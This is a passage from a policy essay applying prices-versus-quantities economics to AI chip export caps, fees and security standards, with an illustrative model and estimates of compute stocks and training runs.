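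Whether a cap should be indexed also depends on correlation. *Indexed Regulation* (Newell and Pizer, 2008) compares fixed caps with caps that rise and fall with some other number, the index. The indexed cap is better if the correlation between the index and the ideal quantity is more than about half the ratio of the index's typical percentage swing to the ideal quantity's. The H200 rule uses American sales as its index. If those swing by 30% and the ideal number of chips for China swings by 20%, the correlation has to exceed about 0.75 before indexing helps.

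### Many buyers

The analysis so far uses one demand curve for all buyers. Weitzman also considered many separate producers, who correspond to chip buyers here. If the government gives each buyer its own quota, some will hold chips they barely need while others go short, whereas a fee sends chips to the buyers who value them most. Unexpected changes in demand also tend to cancel out across independent buyers, so total sales are steadier under a fee. If these changes have correlation ρ across n similar buyers, the damage term in the formula shrinks to ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times its earlier value.

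With ten independent buyers and fast-rising damage (d = 1.5), the fee's loss of $25 million becomes a gain of $42.5 million. The gain disappears once the correlation between buyers' demand (ρ) passes about 0.63. AI companies tend to want more chips at the same time and for the same reasons, so ρ is likely to be high.

How much this weakens the case for a real cap depends on what the cap covers. Under a single cap for a whole country, sellers can raise their prices, and the chips still go to the buyers who value them most. Weitzman noted that when a market divides a fixed total, the one-buyer formula applies again. The waste arises between countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, gave every capped country the same basic allowance, whatever the size of its economy, and no country could sell its unused share to another.

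Several governments may also be setting rules at once. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) shows that when their uncertainties are independent, each should still follow the original formula, using its own costs and benefits. A country that expects to bear little of the damage from misused chips will have a flatter damage curve than the United States, and may reasonably prefer a fee where the United States prefers a cap.

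### A tax that rises with the damage

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that Weitzman's comparison was unfair to taxes because he allowed the government only one fixed rate. If damage rises with volume, the tax can rise too. The government publishes a schedule in which the charge on each chip equals the damage that chip does, and buyers stop when the next chip is worth less to them than its charge.

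In the case with d at 1.5, where the flat fee did worse than the cap, the charge is now $20,000 on the 30,000th chip and rises by $1.50 with each chip after it. Buyers stop at 34,000 chips if demand is high and at 26,000 if it is low. Both quantities are exactly right, and the government didn't have to predict demand to get them. The schedule does better than the cap by $20 million and better than the flat fee by $45 million.

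To write the schedule, the government needs to know only the damage curve, while to pick the best cap or the best flat fee it must also know the range of possible demand. If it is unsure about the damage, it should charge the expected damage. Kaplow and Shavell treat a cap as an unusual tax schedule that charges nothing up to the limit and an infinite amount beyond it. That is a poor match for damage that rises smoothly, but a decent one for damage that jumps at a threshold.

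Weitzman had partly conceded the point in 1974, admitting that he had no good theoretical reason to consider only a single price or a single quantity. He said he did so because they are simple and familiar, and he thought a full schedule would be expensive to draw up and hard to understand. Kaplow and Shavell answer that taxpayers cope with graduated income tax every year.

Their case is strongest when one firm causes all the harm, because that firm knows its own total. With many firms, the right charge for each depends on what the others do, and nobody knows the total until the period ends. They expect firms to learn to estimate it after a few rounds. Because Nvidia dominates the market, chips are closer to the one-firm case than most pollution is, so a charge that rose with Nvidia's total sales to a country would be workable in theory.

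In practice, the constitutional ban on export taxes is an obstacle to taxing chip exports. Mistakes would also be harder to correct than with pollution. Kaplow and Shavell argue that even a flat tax does better than it seems to, because the government watches how firms respond and adjusts the rate, but they have in mind pollution rules that run for decades. A regulator can raise a pollution tax that was too low the year before, whereas chips sold too cheaply this year will be in a foreign data centre for years, and their owner can copy the weights of any model trained on them. BIS would also have to adjust the rate much faster than it rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

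### Guarding against the worst case

Zi Yang Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), which takes its title from Weitzman, favours a ceiling even though it lets the government use any tax schedule. In Kang's model, buyers differ in how much they want a good and in how much harm each unit does in their hands. The government knows the distribution of demand and the average harm, μ, but not whether the buyers who want the good most also do the most harm. Everyone faces the same schedule, and each buyer's payment depends only on its own purchases. The government picks the schedule that does best in the worst case consistent with what it knows.

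The theorem for harmful goods is that the best policy is a ceiling on how much each buyer can buy. Buyers who want less than the ceiling buy what they want untaxed, and the rest buy up to the ceiling. In the worst case, all the harm comes from whoever holds the most, so total harm depends only on the largest holding. A tax on smaller purchases would make those buyers worse off without reducing the worst-case harm.

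In a simple example with 100 buyers, eighty want 1,000 chips each. The other twenty want up to 20,000 each, and their next chip is worth $20,000 minus $1 for every chip they already hold. Averaged over the buyers, a chip does $3,000 of harm. In the worst case, the twenty large buyers cause all of it, so each of their chips does $15,000 of harm. Their next chip is worth that much when they hold 5,000, so the ceiling is 5,000 chips per buyer, which does not affect the eighty small buyers.

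If the government knows that buyers who want more do more harm per unit, Kang's best policy is still the ceiling. If it knows that they do less harm per unit, the best policy is a uniform tax equal to the average harm. In the example, the tax would be $3,000 a chip, and the large buyers would take 17,000 each.

BIS has held both beliefs at different times. It first worried about small military purchases, which suggests that small buyers may be the most dangerous and, by Kang's theorem, that a fee is the better tool. It later worried about large clusters, which points to a ceiling. But a fee equal to the average harm would hardly deter a military laboratory. In the model, such a buyer may keep buying, because the fee is meant to balance total harm against total value.

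Kang's result also depends on how much harm a single chip could do. If the government knows the most harm or benefit a unit could produce, the best policy for a beneficial good becomes a subsidy with two rates. For a harmful good, the equivalent would be a low tax on a buyer's first units and a high tax on the rest. The high tax acts as a ceiling on quantity once it exceeds what anyone would pay. With AI, nobody can be confident that the worst harm per chip is small, so a ceiling is probably still the best policy.

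A supplement to the paper applies the same reasoning to Weitzman's problem, in which the government can't see an industry's costs. Kang assumes that the marginal benefit of control is constant. Weitzman's formula clearly favors prices in that case, and favors a quantity only when the damage curve is steep. The government again doesn't know how costs and benefits are related and prepares for the worst. Its best policy, out of all possible schedules, is a fixed quantity set where expected marginal cost equals expected marginal benefit.

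The strength of this argument depends on whether a government should plan for the worst case. Kang says the result describes what a regulator would choose when information is scarce and the aim is to guarantee a minimum outcome. A government with decent intelligence about its customers would lose valuable sales by ignoring that intelligence, because it would turn away large buyers it has good reason to trust. The model also leaves out resale, and a ceiling on each buyer does little if one buyer can use ten front companies that each buy up to the limit.

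Kang and Weitzman both take the harm from chips as given. In Kang's model, it is a fixed trait of the buyer that the government can neither see nor change. A conduct standard is an attempt to detect that harm by investigating customers and to reduce it by guarding the machines. A government can use these theorems to choose between a cap and a fee, but they don't settle whether a cap is better than a conduct standard.

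## What changes when the alternative to a cap is a standard of conduct?

A conduct standard regulates how owners take care of their chips, which a cap doesn't, but it lets buyers decide how many chips to buy. A fee also leaves that decision to buyers, but it doesn't make any chip safer. Some of the reasoning about prices and quantities therefore applies to conduct standards, but some of it has to change.

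### Care and activity

Accident law has the same problem. Under a negligence rule, people who cause an accident pay for it only if they were careless, while under strict liability they pay either way. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, pointed out that harm depends both on how carefully people act and on how much they do, and that a negligence rule governs only their care. Drivers who take due care never have to pay, so they decide how far to drive by considering only what the trip is worth to them. Careful drivers still hit some pedestrians, and more miles mean more accidents, so people drive too much.

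Businesses behave the same way. If careful taxi drivers owe nothing for injuries, competition pushes fares down to the cost of running a cab, and passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares would rise by the expected cost of injuries, and passengers would take fewer rides.

Like the taxi driver, a data centre that meets a conduct standard owes nothing for the harm that still occurs, so neither it nor its customers take that harm into account. Suppose guards and customer checks cut the expected harm from $20,000 a chip to $5,000. Buyers will keep buying until the next chip is barely worth its price plus the cost of compliance. The last few thousand chips then each cause $5,000 of expected harm and bring almost no benefit beyond what they cost.

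Shavell found an exception for cases where the victims are also the customers. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning weigh it when deciding how often to eat out, so they go the right amount. The exception doesn't cover cyberattacks, because their victims had no part in the sale of the chips used in them.

In theory, courts could make the standard of care cover how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. Shavell thought they don't because a judge would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, which takes far more knowledge than deciding whether a driver was careful. Judges might also struggle to find out how far someone had driven. Governments can count chips more easily than courts can count miles, but BIS can't work out how many chips Malaysia should have just by counting the ones there.

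Limiting each firm's activity might not be enough either, because too many firms would then enter the industry, a point Shavell credits to the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. BIS's remote-access rule is open to the same objection, because its 12 million TPP threshold applies to each data centre or linked group. Thirty unconnected data centres just under the threshold could together rent Chinese companies the equivalent of about 22,700 H100s without a licence.

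Shavell's argument applies to anything that a standard omits. If courts judge a firm's precautions but ignore its safety research, the firm will do too little research. Similarly, a chip rule that covers only guards and customer checks gives nobody a reason to invest in better locks built into the chips.

Caps have the opposite weakness. Spulber (1985) concluded that a tax on a polluting industry's output, combined with lump-sum payments, could produce the right number of firms at the right size, but would not give them the right incentives to change their methods or clean up their waste. Likewise, if a country may have 20,000 chips whether or not anyone guards them, the cap gives their owners no reason to pay for guards.

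### The cost of care as a tax

A conduct standard reduces chip sales somewhat, because compliance costs money. In the earlier example, buyers want 50,000 chips, and each further chip is worth $1 less to them than the last. If complying with a standard adds $5,000 to the cost of each chip, they buy 45,000, the same number as under a $5,000 fee per chip.

The fee raises $225 million that the government can spend on something else, while complying with the standard uses up $225 million in guards, locks and paperwork. That spending is worthwhile only if it makes the chips safer.

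The hidden tax that a conduct standard puts on chips is also likely to be the wrong size. The right tax would equal the harm done by one more chip, but the cost of complying with the standard has little to do with how much harm remains. A standard that is cheap to meet but prevents little harm hardly discourages buyers, even though the chips are still dangerous, while an expensive standard that prevents most of the harm discourages them from buying chips that are now almost harmless.

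Some of the cost of meeting a standard doesn't depend on the number of chips. If securing a site costs $10 million, that comes to $10,000 a chip for a site with 1,000 chips and $200 a chip for one with 50,000. An extra chip doesn't raise this cost, so a large owner buys as many as before. Small owners may give up or move their chips into someone else's large site. Fewer, larger sites may be easier to inspect, but a government worried about large training clusters might not want to encourage them.

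### Limits per unit and limits in total

Pollution regulators have long used both total limits and limits per unit. In the 1980s, new American power plants could emit no more than 520 nanograms of sulphur dioxide per joule of fuel, so a plant could emit more by burning more fuel. *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control* (Helfand, 1988) compared this kind of rule with several others.

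The firm in Helfand's model uses one input that causes pollution and another that reduces it. It sells its output at a fixed price and chooses the most profitable mix of inputs that the rule allows. Helfand set the strictness of each rule so that all of them led to the same amount of pollution. In a data centre, chips correspond to the input that pollutes and security measures to the input that reduces pollution. The table matches each rule with its nearest equivalent for chips.

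| Pollution rule | Nearest rule for a data centre | Output, from lowest (1) to highest (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on output | Limit on computing services sold | 1 |
| Limit on the polluting input | Cap on chips | 2 |
| Limit on total pollution | Limit on total expected harm | 3 |
| Limit on pollution per unit of output or input | Limit on expected harm per chip | 4 |
| Minimum amount of the cleaning input | Required guards and customer checks | 5 |

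A data centre would produce more under a conduct standard than under a chip cap that allowed the same harm. A limit on total pollution is the most profitable rule for a firm, because the firm can choose between cleaning more and producing less. The equivalent for chips would be a limit on total expected harm, but nobody can measure a data centre's expected harm.

That leaves the chip cap and the two kinds of conduct standard. Helfand's analysis does not determine whether a firm earns more under a limit on the polluting input, the equivalent of a chip cap, or under either conduct standard, because that depends on how well cleaning works and what it costs. In a study of the steel industry by Vinod Thomas, which Helfand cites, requiring firms to spend money on pollution control, or limiting pollution per unit of fuel, cost 30% to 40% more than a plain limit on emissions. But these costs were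 only about 1% to 1.4% of the value of the steel, while restricting the fuel itself cost about 30%. If chips resemble steel, with cheap and effective ways to remove the harm, a cap could be a very expensive way to reduce it.

In Helfand's model, requiring more of the cleaning input can also lead a firm to use more of the polluting input when the two make each other more productive. A data centre with good security might attract banks and hospitals that would not have used an unguarded one, and then buy more chips to serve them.

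Limits per unit also give firms a reason to increase whatever the rule divides by. Helfand mentions the Environmental Protection Agency's worry that if it limited water pollution per unit of water used, factories would use more water and clean up nothing. The H200 rule divides shipments to China by shipments within the United States, so Nvidia could raise its allowance for China by selling more H200s in the United States at a discount, without making any chip in China safer.

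Helfand expected the choice of rule to depend partly on who benefits from it. Regulators made coal-fired power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, partly because eastern politicians wanted to protect mining jobs. Plants could otherwise have met a pollution limit by switching from high-sulphur eastern coal to low-sulphur western coal. Helfand reasoned that groups tied to an input, such as labour unions, favour rules that keep its use high. Nvidia supplies the input that a cap on computing power restricts, so it should be expected to prefer conduct standards, whichever rule is better for everyone else.

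Helfand developed the comparison further in a thesis, *Standards versus standards*, and in a 1991 article of the same name. The thesis recommends total limits when firms are similar and limits on pollution per unit of output when they vary greatly. A uniform total limit can be far too tight for a large firm and have no effect on a small one. The Diffusion Rule's equal country allowances had this problem, whereas a rule on how each chip is handled adjusts to the buyer's size.

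### Rules on methods and rules on results

A conduct standard can prescribe what people must do or what they must achieve. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car, where a regulator can require a particular catalytic converter or limit what comes out of the exhaust. Most rules fall between the two. An American court once remarked that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights.

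American presidents have told agencies since at least 1993 to prefer rules that set results over rules that prescribe methods. Firms usually know more than regulators about their own operations, and they can look for cheaper ways to reach the target. A rule that prescribes methods can also keep an old technology in use after something better appears. This is a serious drawback for AI, because a security device that BIS named in a rule this year might be obsolete in two years.

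Rules on results work only if somebody can measure the results. This has been difficult even for engine exhaust, which comes out of a pipe where it can be tested. Montgomery and colleagues quote an account of how the Environmental Protection Agency added so many testing requirements to its limits on nitrogen oxides that manufacturers now employ teams of engineers to understand them. The results that chip rules aim to prevent are mostly rare and secret. A data centre can go for years without incident because it checks its customers well, or because the customers it failed to check have not yet caused harm.

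Conduct standards also need penalties large enough to change what firms do. Hueth and Melkonyan (2003), in *Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation*, model a firm that could do more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a cloud company worth $200 million could fail to prevent a $10 billion disaster, and that $10 million of extra security would make the disaster one percentage point less likely. The spending would save society $100 million on average but save the company at most $2 million, because the company can't lose more than it owns. So it would not spend the money. Strict liability would fail here for the same reason.

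Hueth and Melkonyan divide rules on methods into design standards, which require a particular technology, and process standards, under which the regulator monitors how the firm uses its technology. In their model, a design standard works best when the regulator knows nearly as much as the firm about the available technologies and pollution is expensive to measure. A process standard works best when the firm's actions are cheap to monitor. The regulator can also combine approaches, for example by penalizing bad results modestly to encourage the firm to choose a good technology, then inspecting how the firm runs it.

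Food safety rules are a mixture of this kind. American seafood, meat and juice processors have to identify the points where their products could become contaminated and write their own procedures for monitoring them. Inspectors then check that the system works. The H200 rule's case-by-case review of physical security is closer to this than the Diffusion Rule's fixed baseline was. BIS probably knows less than a large cloud company about how to secure a data centre, which favours the H200 rule's approach. But that approach also depends on inspection, which is much harder in China than in an American food plant.

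Market power further weakens the usual preference for rules on results. Marino (1995), in *Are safety and environmental performance standards optimal regulatory instruments?*, showed that such rules are generally not the best choice when the firm's market is imperfectly competitive and safety measures change the cost of producing each unit. Both conditions plausibly hold for AI chips, since Nvidia has few rivals and security adds to the cost of using each chip.

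A government could try to make a standard cheaper to meet by letting firms trade their obligations, so that companies with low security costs do more than required and sell the credit to others. But Montero (2005), in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, found that uniform standards can do better than tradable permits when the regulator sees each firm's technology but neither its emissions nor its output. An inspector can check a data centre's locks much more easily than what its chips are computing, so a market in security credits might let the most dangerous sites buy credits instead of improving their own security.

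### A model of the choice

A small model can show how effective a conduct standard has to be to beat a cap. It is an illustration with invented numbers, so its results are not estimates for real chips. These are its parts:

- **Buyers' value.** Buyers gain (a + θ)q − bq²/2 from q chips. The first chip is worth a + θ more than its price, and b is how quickly the value falls with each further chip. The surprise in demand, θ, averages zero and has variance σ².
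- **Damage.** The chips do δhq + kh²q²/2 of damage. Without a standard, h is 1, so the first chip does δ of damage and k is how much the damage rises with each further chip.
- **The standard.** It costs c per chip and lowers h, the residual exposure, to somewhere between 0 and 1.

(δ and c had different meanings in Weitzman's formula.) Damage depends on h times q. This assumes that 1,000 chips with an h of 0.3 are as dangerous as 300 unprotected chips.

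A cap fixes q before anyone knows θ. Since θ averages zero, the expected gain is

(a − δ)q − (b + k)q²/2.

This is largest when q = (a − δ)/(b + k), and the best cap therefore yields

**(a − δ)²/(2(b + k)).**

Under the standard, buyers stop when the next chip is worth only the cost of compliance, so a + θ − bq = c. Write m for the average number they buy, (a − c)/b. They then buy m + θ/b chips, and their gain after paying for compliance is bq²/2. The average of q² is m² + σ²/b², because sales that vary have a higher average square than sales that don't. Subtracting the expected damage leaves

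**½(b − kh²)(m² + σ²/b²) − δhm.**

To keep the numbers small, this example uses blocks of 5,000 chips and measures value per chip in units of $5,000, so one unit of total value is $25 million. Let a = 10, b = 1, δ = 2, c = 1 and σ² = 4. Demand and its typical surprises are the same as in the earlier comparison of a cap with a fee. The first unprotected chip does $10,000 of damage, and the standard costs $5,000 a chip.

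If k = 1, each unprotected chip does $1 more damage than the last. The best cap is then 20,000 chips, which yields 16 units, or $400 million. If k = 4, each does $4 more damage than the last, and the best cap falls to 8,000 chips, which yields 6.4 units, or $160 million. Under the standard, buyers take 55,000 chips when demand is $10,000 higher than expected and 35,000 when it is $10,000 lower, an average of 45,000 for either value of k. How much the standard yields depends on h.

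| Residual exposure (h) under the standard | Net gain if damage rises slowly (k = 1) | Net gain if damage rises fast (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $930 million | $803 million |
| 0.4 | $713 million | $203 million |
| 0.6 | $410 million | −$738 million |
| 0.8 | $23 million | −$2,018 million |
| *Best cap, no standard* | *$400 million* | *$160 million* |

If k = 1, the standard beats the cap only if it removes at least about 39% of the exposure (h below 0.61). If k = 4, it has to remove at least about 59% (h below 0.41). A government that fears steeply rising damage therefore needs a better standard before it gives up its cap, and loses much more if the standard turns out to be poor.

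The table also shows Shavell's problem. If h is 0.5 and k is 1, the last of the 45,000 chips does $16,250 of damage, while its buyer gains nothing after paying for compliance. The standard still does better than the cap, though adding some limit on volume would improve it further.

#### Uncertainty about demand and about the standard

Uncertainty about demand adds σ²(b − kh²)/(2b²) to the standard's yield and nothing to the cap's. This is Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity, but with the slope of marginal damage reduced from k to kh² by the standard. Uncertainty therefore favours the standard when b exceeds kh², meaning that the marginal value of chips falls faster than the remaining marginal damage rises. Halving h cuts the slope of damage to a quarter, so even a mediocre standard can reverse Weitzman's advice to fix a quantity. With b = 1 and k = 4, for example,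 the formula favours a fixed quantity when there is no protection (h = 1), but favours letting the number vary once h is below 0.5.

If b is less than kh², both terms in the standard's yield are negative, and selling no chips would be better. So in this model, uncertainty about demand always helps a standard that is good enough to beat the cap, but only slightly. Without uncertainty, the break-even value of h would be 0.59 instead of 0.61 when k = 1, and it would barely change when k = 4.

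Uncertainty about the standard itself is a bigger problem. Suppose k = 4 and the government thinks h is 0.4, so that the standard should beat the cap by $43 million. If h is in fact equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the average is still 0.4, but the standard's expected gain falls from $203 million to about $33 million, well below the cap's $160 million. This happens because damage grows with the square of h, so an unexpectedly leaky standard adds more damage than an unexpectedly tight one removes. When k = 1, the same uncertainty reduces the standard's gain only to $670 million, and the standard still beats the cap easily. So where damage rises steeply, a government needs good evidence of how well its standard works, not just a favourable best guess, before relying on it.

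#### How far the results depend on the assumptions

A higher compliance cost makes the standard less attractive, but the effect is smaller when damage rises steeply. If the cost rises from $5,000 to $15,000 a chip, the break-even value of h falls from 0.61 to 0.42 when k = 1, but only from 0.41 to 0.37 when k = 4. The extra cost leads buyers to take 10,000 fewer chips, and when damage rises steeply, the country is better off without those chips.

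The squared h matters more. Squaring h fits a standard that leaks a little everywhere, so barred users get some fraction of the computing time and the danger depends on how much of it they can combine. Another standard might work perfectly until it fails everywhere at once, for example because every site uses the same faulty software to check its customers. In that case, h is the probability of failure, and the expected damage is h(δq + kq²/2). The break-even values drop to about 0.44 when k = 1 and 0.19 when k = 4, so when damage is steep, the standard would have to work about 81% of the time to beat a cap. Requiring several different protections may be safer than requiring the best one everywhere.

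The model also leaves out the seller's profit. If Nvidia made $10,000 on each chip and the government counted that as a benefit, the break-even value when k = 1 would rise from 0.61 to 0.73, because the standard lets Nvidia sell many more chips. A government that cared only about security would ignore the profit and might also give less weight to foreign buyers' gains, which would favour the cap.

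Another simplification is that every buyer is equally dangerous. A hospital's chips may do almost no harm with or without a standard, while a military laboratory's may do a great deal. The comparison depends on the share of harm that the standard removes, which can differ greatly from the share of buyers who comply. If one buyer in ten would do all the harm and ignores the rules, h stays close to 1 even if the other 90% guard their chips perfectly. The standard then costs the harmless buyers $5,000 a chip and prevents almost no harm. But if the checks stop the dangerous buyer from getting chips at all, h could be close to zero, and the standard could be far better than a cap that makes hospitals compete with the laboratory for 20,000 chips.

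Finally, the model assumes that both rules hold perfectly and cost nothing to check. Exactly 20,000 chips arrive under the cap, and every buyer under the standard does what it promised. In practice, smugglers can break a cap, and a customer can show an inspector a well-guarded building and then rent out the chips inside to anyone. Evading either rule would change the break-even values, as would the salaries of the inspectors needed to catch it.

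## How fast does the danger grow with each extra chip?

In the model that compared a cap with a conduct standard, the standard had to remove at least 39% of the exposure if damage rose slowly with volume, and at least 59% if it rose fast. Both rates were invented. Nobody has measured the real rate, because most of the disasters that governments fear have never happened. But researchers have good estimates of how much computing power exists and how much the leading AI models need, and these narrow the range of possible rates.

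### How much computing power exists

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Installing chips takes weeks or months, so probably 12 to 16 million were running. The total had tripled in a year. New sales now double about every nine months, which is slower than in 2023, when they grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI.

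The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory) together probably used less than half of the total in operation. The rest went to smaller AI companies, image generators, recommender systems and other ordinary uses. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

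Individual sites are growing even faster than the total. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. When BIS published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a country's cap of 50,000 was half the capacity of that site. By May 2026 the largest had 760,000, and the same cap would have been a fifteenth of it. With no cap in force, one campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia had reached 280,000 by January 2026. That is more than five times what the rule would have allowed the whole country, although trusted American companies could have brought in some of those chips under their own allowances.

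### What could 50,000 chips train?

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵, or 21 million billion billion. The number a cluster can perform is its number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each, the length of the run, and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. This formula gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their top speed, according to a reader's comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 online essay. A quarter as many chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁶.

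The table shows how long 50,000 H100s would need, at the same 40%, to match some leading models.

| Model | Estimated operations | Time for 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 6 weeks |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 months |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1 year |
| A leading model of 2028 (projected) | 2 × 10²⁸ | 16 years |

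The GPT-4, Claude and Grok 4 figures come from Epoch AI, which calls the Claude figure speculative. The last two come from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), a forecast posted online. Anthropic has not published a figure for Mythos, but *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt also guessed about 10²⁷, based on the company's total computing power.

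In 2025, a country could have trained a leading model without exceeding its cap. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the aim as keeping capped countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10²⁶ operations. A single developer with a country's whole allocation of 50,000 chips would have passed 10²⁶ in a month. The cap would have kept the country behind only if its banks, universities and cloud companies had divided the chips among themselves, as they probably would have. By 2026, training a leading model on the same 50,000 chips would have taken a year. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed cap that is loose at first soon becomes very tight.

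These times are rough. Training on 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones would double them. A country that used its allocation on GB300s would get about a third less 8-bit computing power, because BIS counts those chips by their 4-bit speed. But Rhodium Group notes that slower chips such as the H20 didn't count against the cap, so buyers could have added as many as they liked. A capped developer could also train for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training since 2018, but Epoch AI thinks this trend may end soon, and a developer that spends two years on one model gives up the chance to train a better one.

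The growth of the largest runs may also slow. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI doubts it can keep growing at the same rate unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

The indexed cap on H200s for China is much looser. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, which would let China buy up to 850,000. Those chips could do about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, four times the estimate for Mythos 5. Even the roughly 80,000 that Nvidia appears to have sold in one quarter could match Grok 4's total in three months if a single company had them all.

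### A threshold

If serious harm requires a model that only a huge cluster can train, a country's first 1,000 chips add almost no danger and the chips that complete the cluster add a great deal. BIS (2025) gave a similar reason for the country caps. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of locks built into chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also expect that anyone secretly breaking international rules on AI development would need many chips.

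Sudden jumps in ability would make the threshold sharper. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Early versions could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then they improved quickly. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from the scoring, because steady improvement looks like a leap if a sum counts only when every digit is right. The article answers that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter. This seems right for security, since a program that almost breaks into a bank has still failed.

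If the government knew where the threshold was, it could set a cap just below it, but usually it won't know. Suppose a $1 billion disaster becomes possible at some number of chips, and officials think this number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000. Each chip, from the first to the last, then adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of reaching the threshold, or $10,000 of expected damage. Marginal damage is therefore constant, and under Weitzman's formula that makes a fee better than a cap.

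But if officials are sure that nothing below 40,000 chips is dangerous, the first 40,000 do no expected damage and each later one does about $16,700. A cap of 40,000 then prevents the disaster. A threshold therefore favours a cap only if the government has a fair idea of where the threshold is. The government will also need to keep checking, because the threshold falls as training methods improve. The article cites research finding that these improvements have the same effect as doubling computing power about every nine months. At that rate, a cap that was just low enough in January 2025 would be about 16 times too high by January 2028.

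### Steady growth

People can also do harm by running models that already exist, and for that each chip is about as useful as the last. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calculated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that 100,000 H200s could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month, or about 8,000 per chip. The same applies to fraud and hacking, since twice as many chips can run twice as many scam conversations.

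Aarne and Petrie think even a few chips would be enough to break rules on how people use models, and that larger violations would take more chips. Copying a powerful model off protected chips might take only one compromised chip. If so, no cap above zero would prevent theft, but good security might.

If each unprotected chip in the model does the same $10,000 of damage, a conduct standard has to remove about 42% of the exposure to beat a cap, slightly more than the 39% it needs when damage rises slowly. The best cap would then be 40,000 chips, nearly as many as buyers would take under the standard.

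Each extra chip may not add the same amount of harm. The added harm would shrink if criminals ran out of easy victims, and grow if attacks overwhelmed the people who repair the damage.

### Diminishing returns

A developer with more chips gets a better model, but each improvement takes more chips than the last. Nesov measures progress on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10,000 chips to 20,000 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. On that scale, each chip added in the smaller step contributes ten times as much as each chip added in the larger one.

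Some recent models fit this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took more than three times as many operations as training Claude Opus 4, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better. Some observers attribute this to poorer training methods at xAI. OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. But OpenAI probably used more for GPT-5 in total, including experiments, so the size of the final run understates how many chips a developer needs.

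If the first chips are the most dangerous, a cap makes little sense unless it is close to zero. If each further chip does $0.50 less damage than the last, the fee in Weitzman's example does better than the cap by $75 million, three times its advantage when damage rose by $0.50 a chip. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders is harmless if danger begins with a huge cluster, but it is a serious gap if danger begins with the first few racks.

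A better model can do disproportionately more harm, though. A slightly better hacking program might break into many more computers. Damage per chip rises with the number of chips if each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the harm by more than ten. If it multiplies the harm by 100, total damage grows with the square of the number of chips and a cap is valuable, but if it multiplies the harm by five, each further chip adds less damage than the last. Nobody knows which is closer, and studies of how model quality improves with scale can't settle it because they don't measure harm.

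### Danger relative to what defenders hold

A hacker's AI is less dangerous if the software company has already used a better one to find the same holes. On this view, the number of chips in hostile hands matters less than how it compares with the number defenders have. The country cap of 50,000 chips was about 0.75% of all chips sold by the end of 2024 and 0.25% of all chips sold by the end of 2025. A fixed cap therefore gets tighter every year if danger is relative, but looser if danger depends on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon. A government that believes danger is relative should prefer an indexed cap.

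If Epoch AI's national shares are applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the United States would have about 14.4 million and China about 2 million, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Another 850,000 H200s would have cut the ratio to about five to one. That is a modest change for a country, but it could be a big one for a single company. IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would have put DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, level with xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as of March 2026. If a rival becomes a threat only when it nears parity, the damage from each extra chip rises steeply near that point, and a limit on each company would matter more than a limit on the country.

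A little evidence suggests that defenders are keeping up so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, between the two polls. But three months is a short time, and a poll of consumers can't detect spying on a defence ministry. Defenders' chips are also much less useful against some other harms. Once a disease is spreading, for example, having ten times as many chips as a terrorist doesn't help quickly.

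Each of these curves probably describes some harms well. Designing a new weapon with a leading model looks most like a threshold, fraud looks like steady growth, and hacking is partly a contest between attackers and defenders. A cap makes the most sense for a government that worries mainly about leading models trained abroad and has some idea of how many chips it takes to train one.

### A growing stock and a yearly limit

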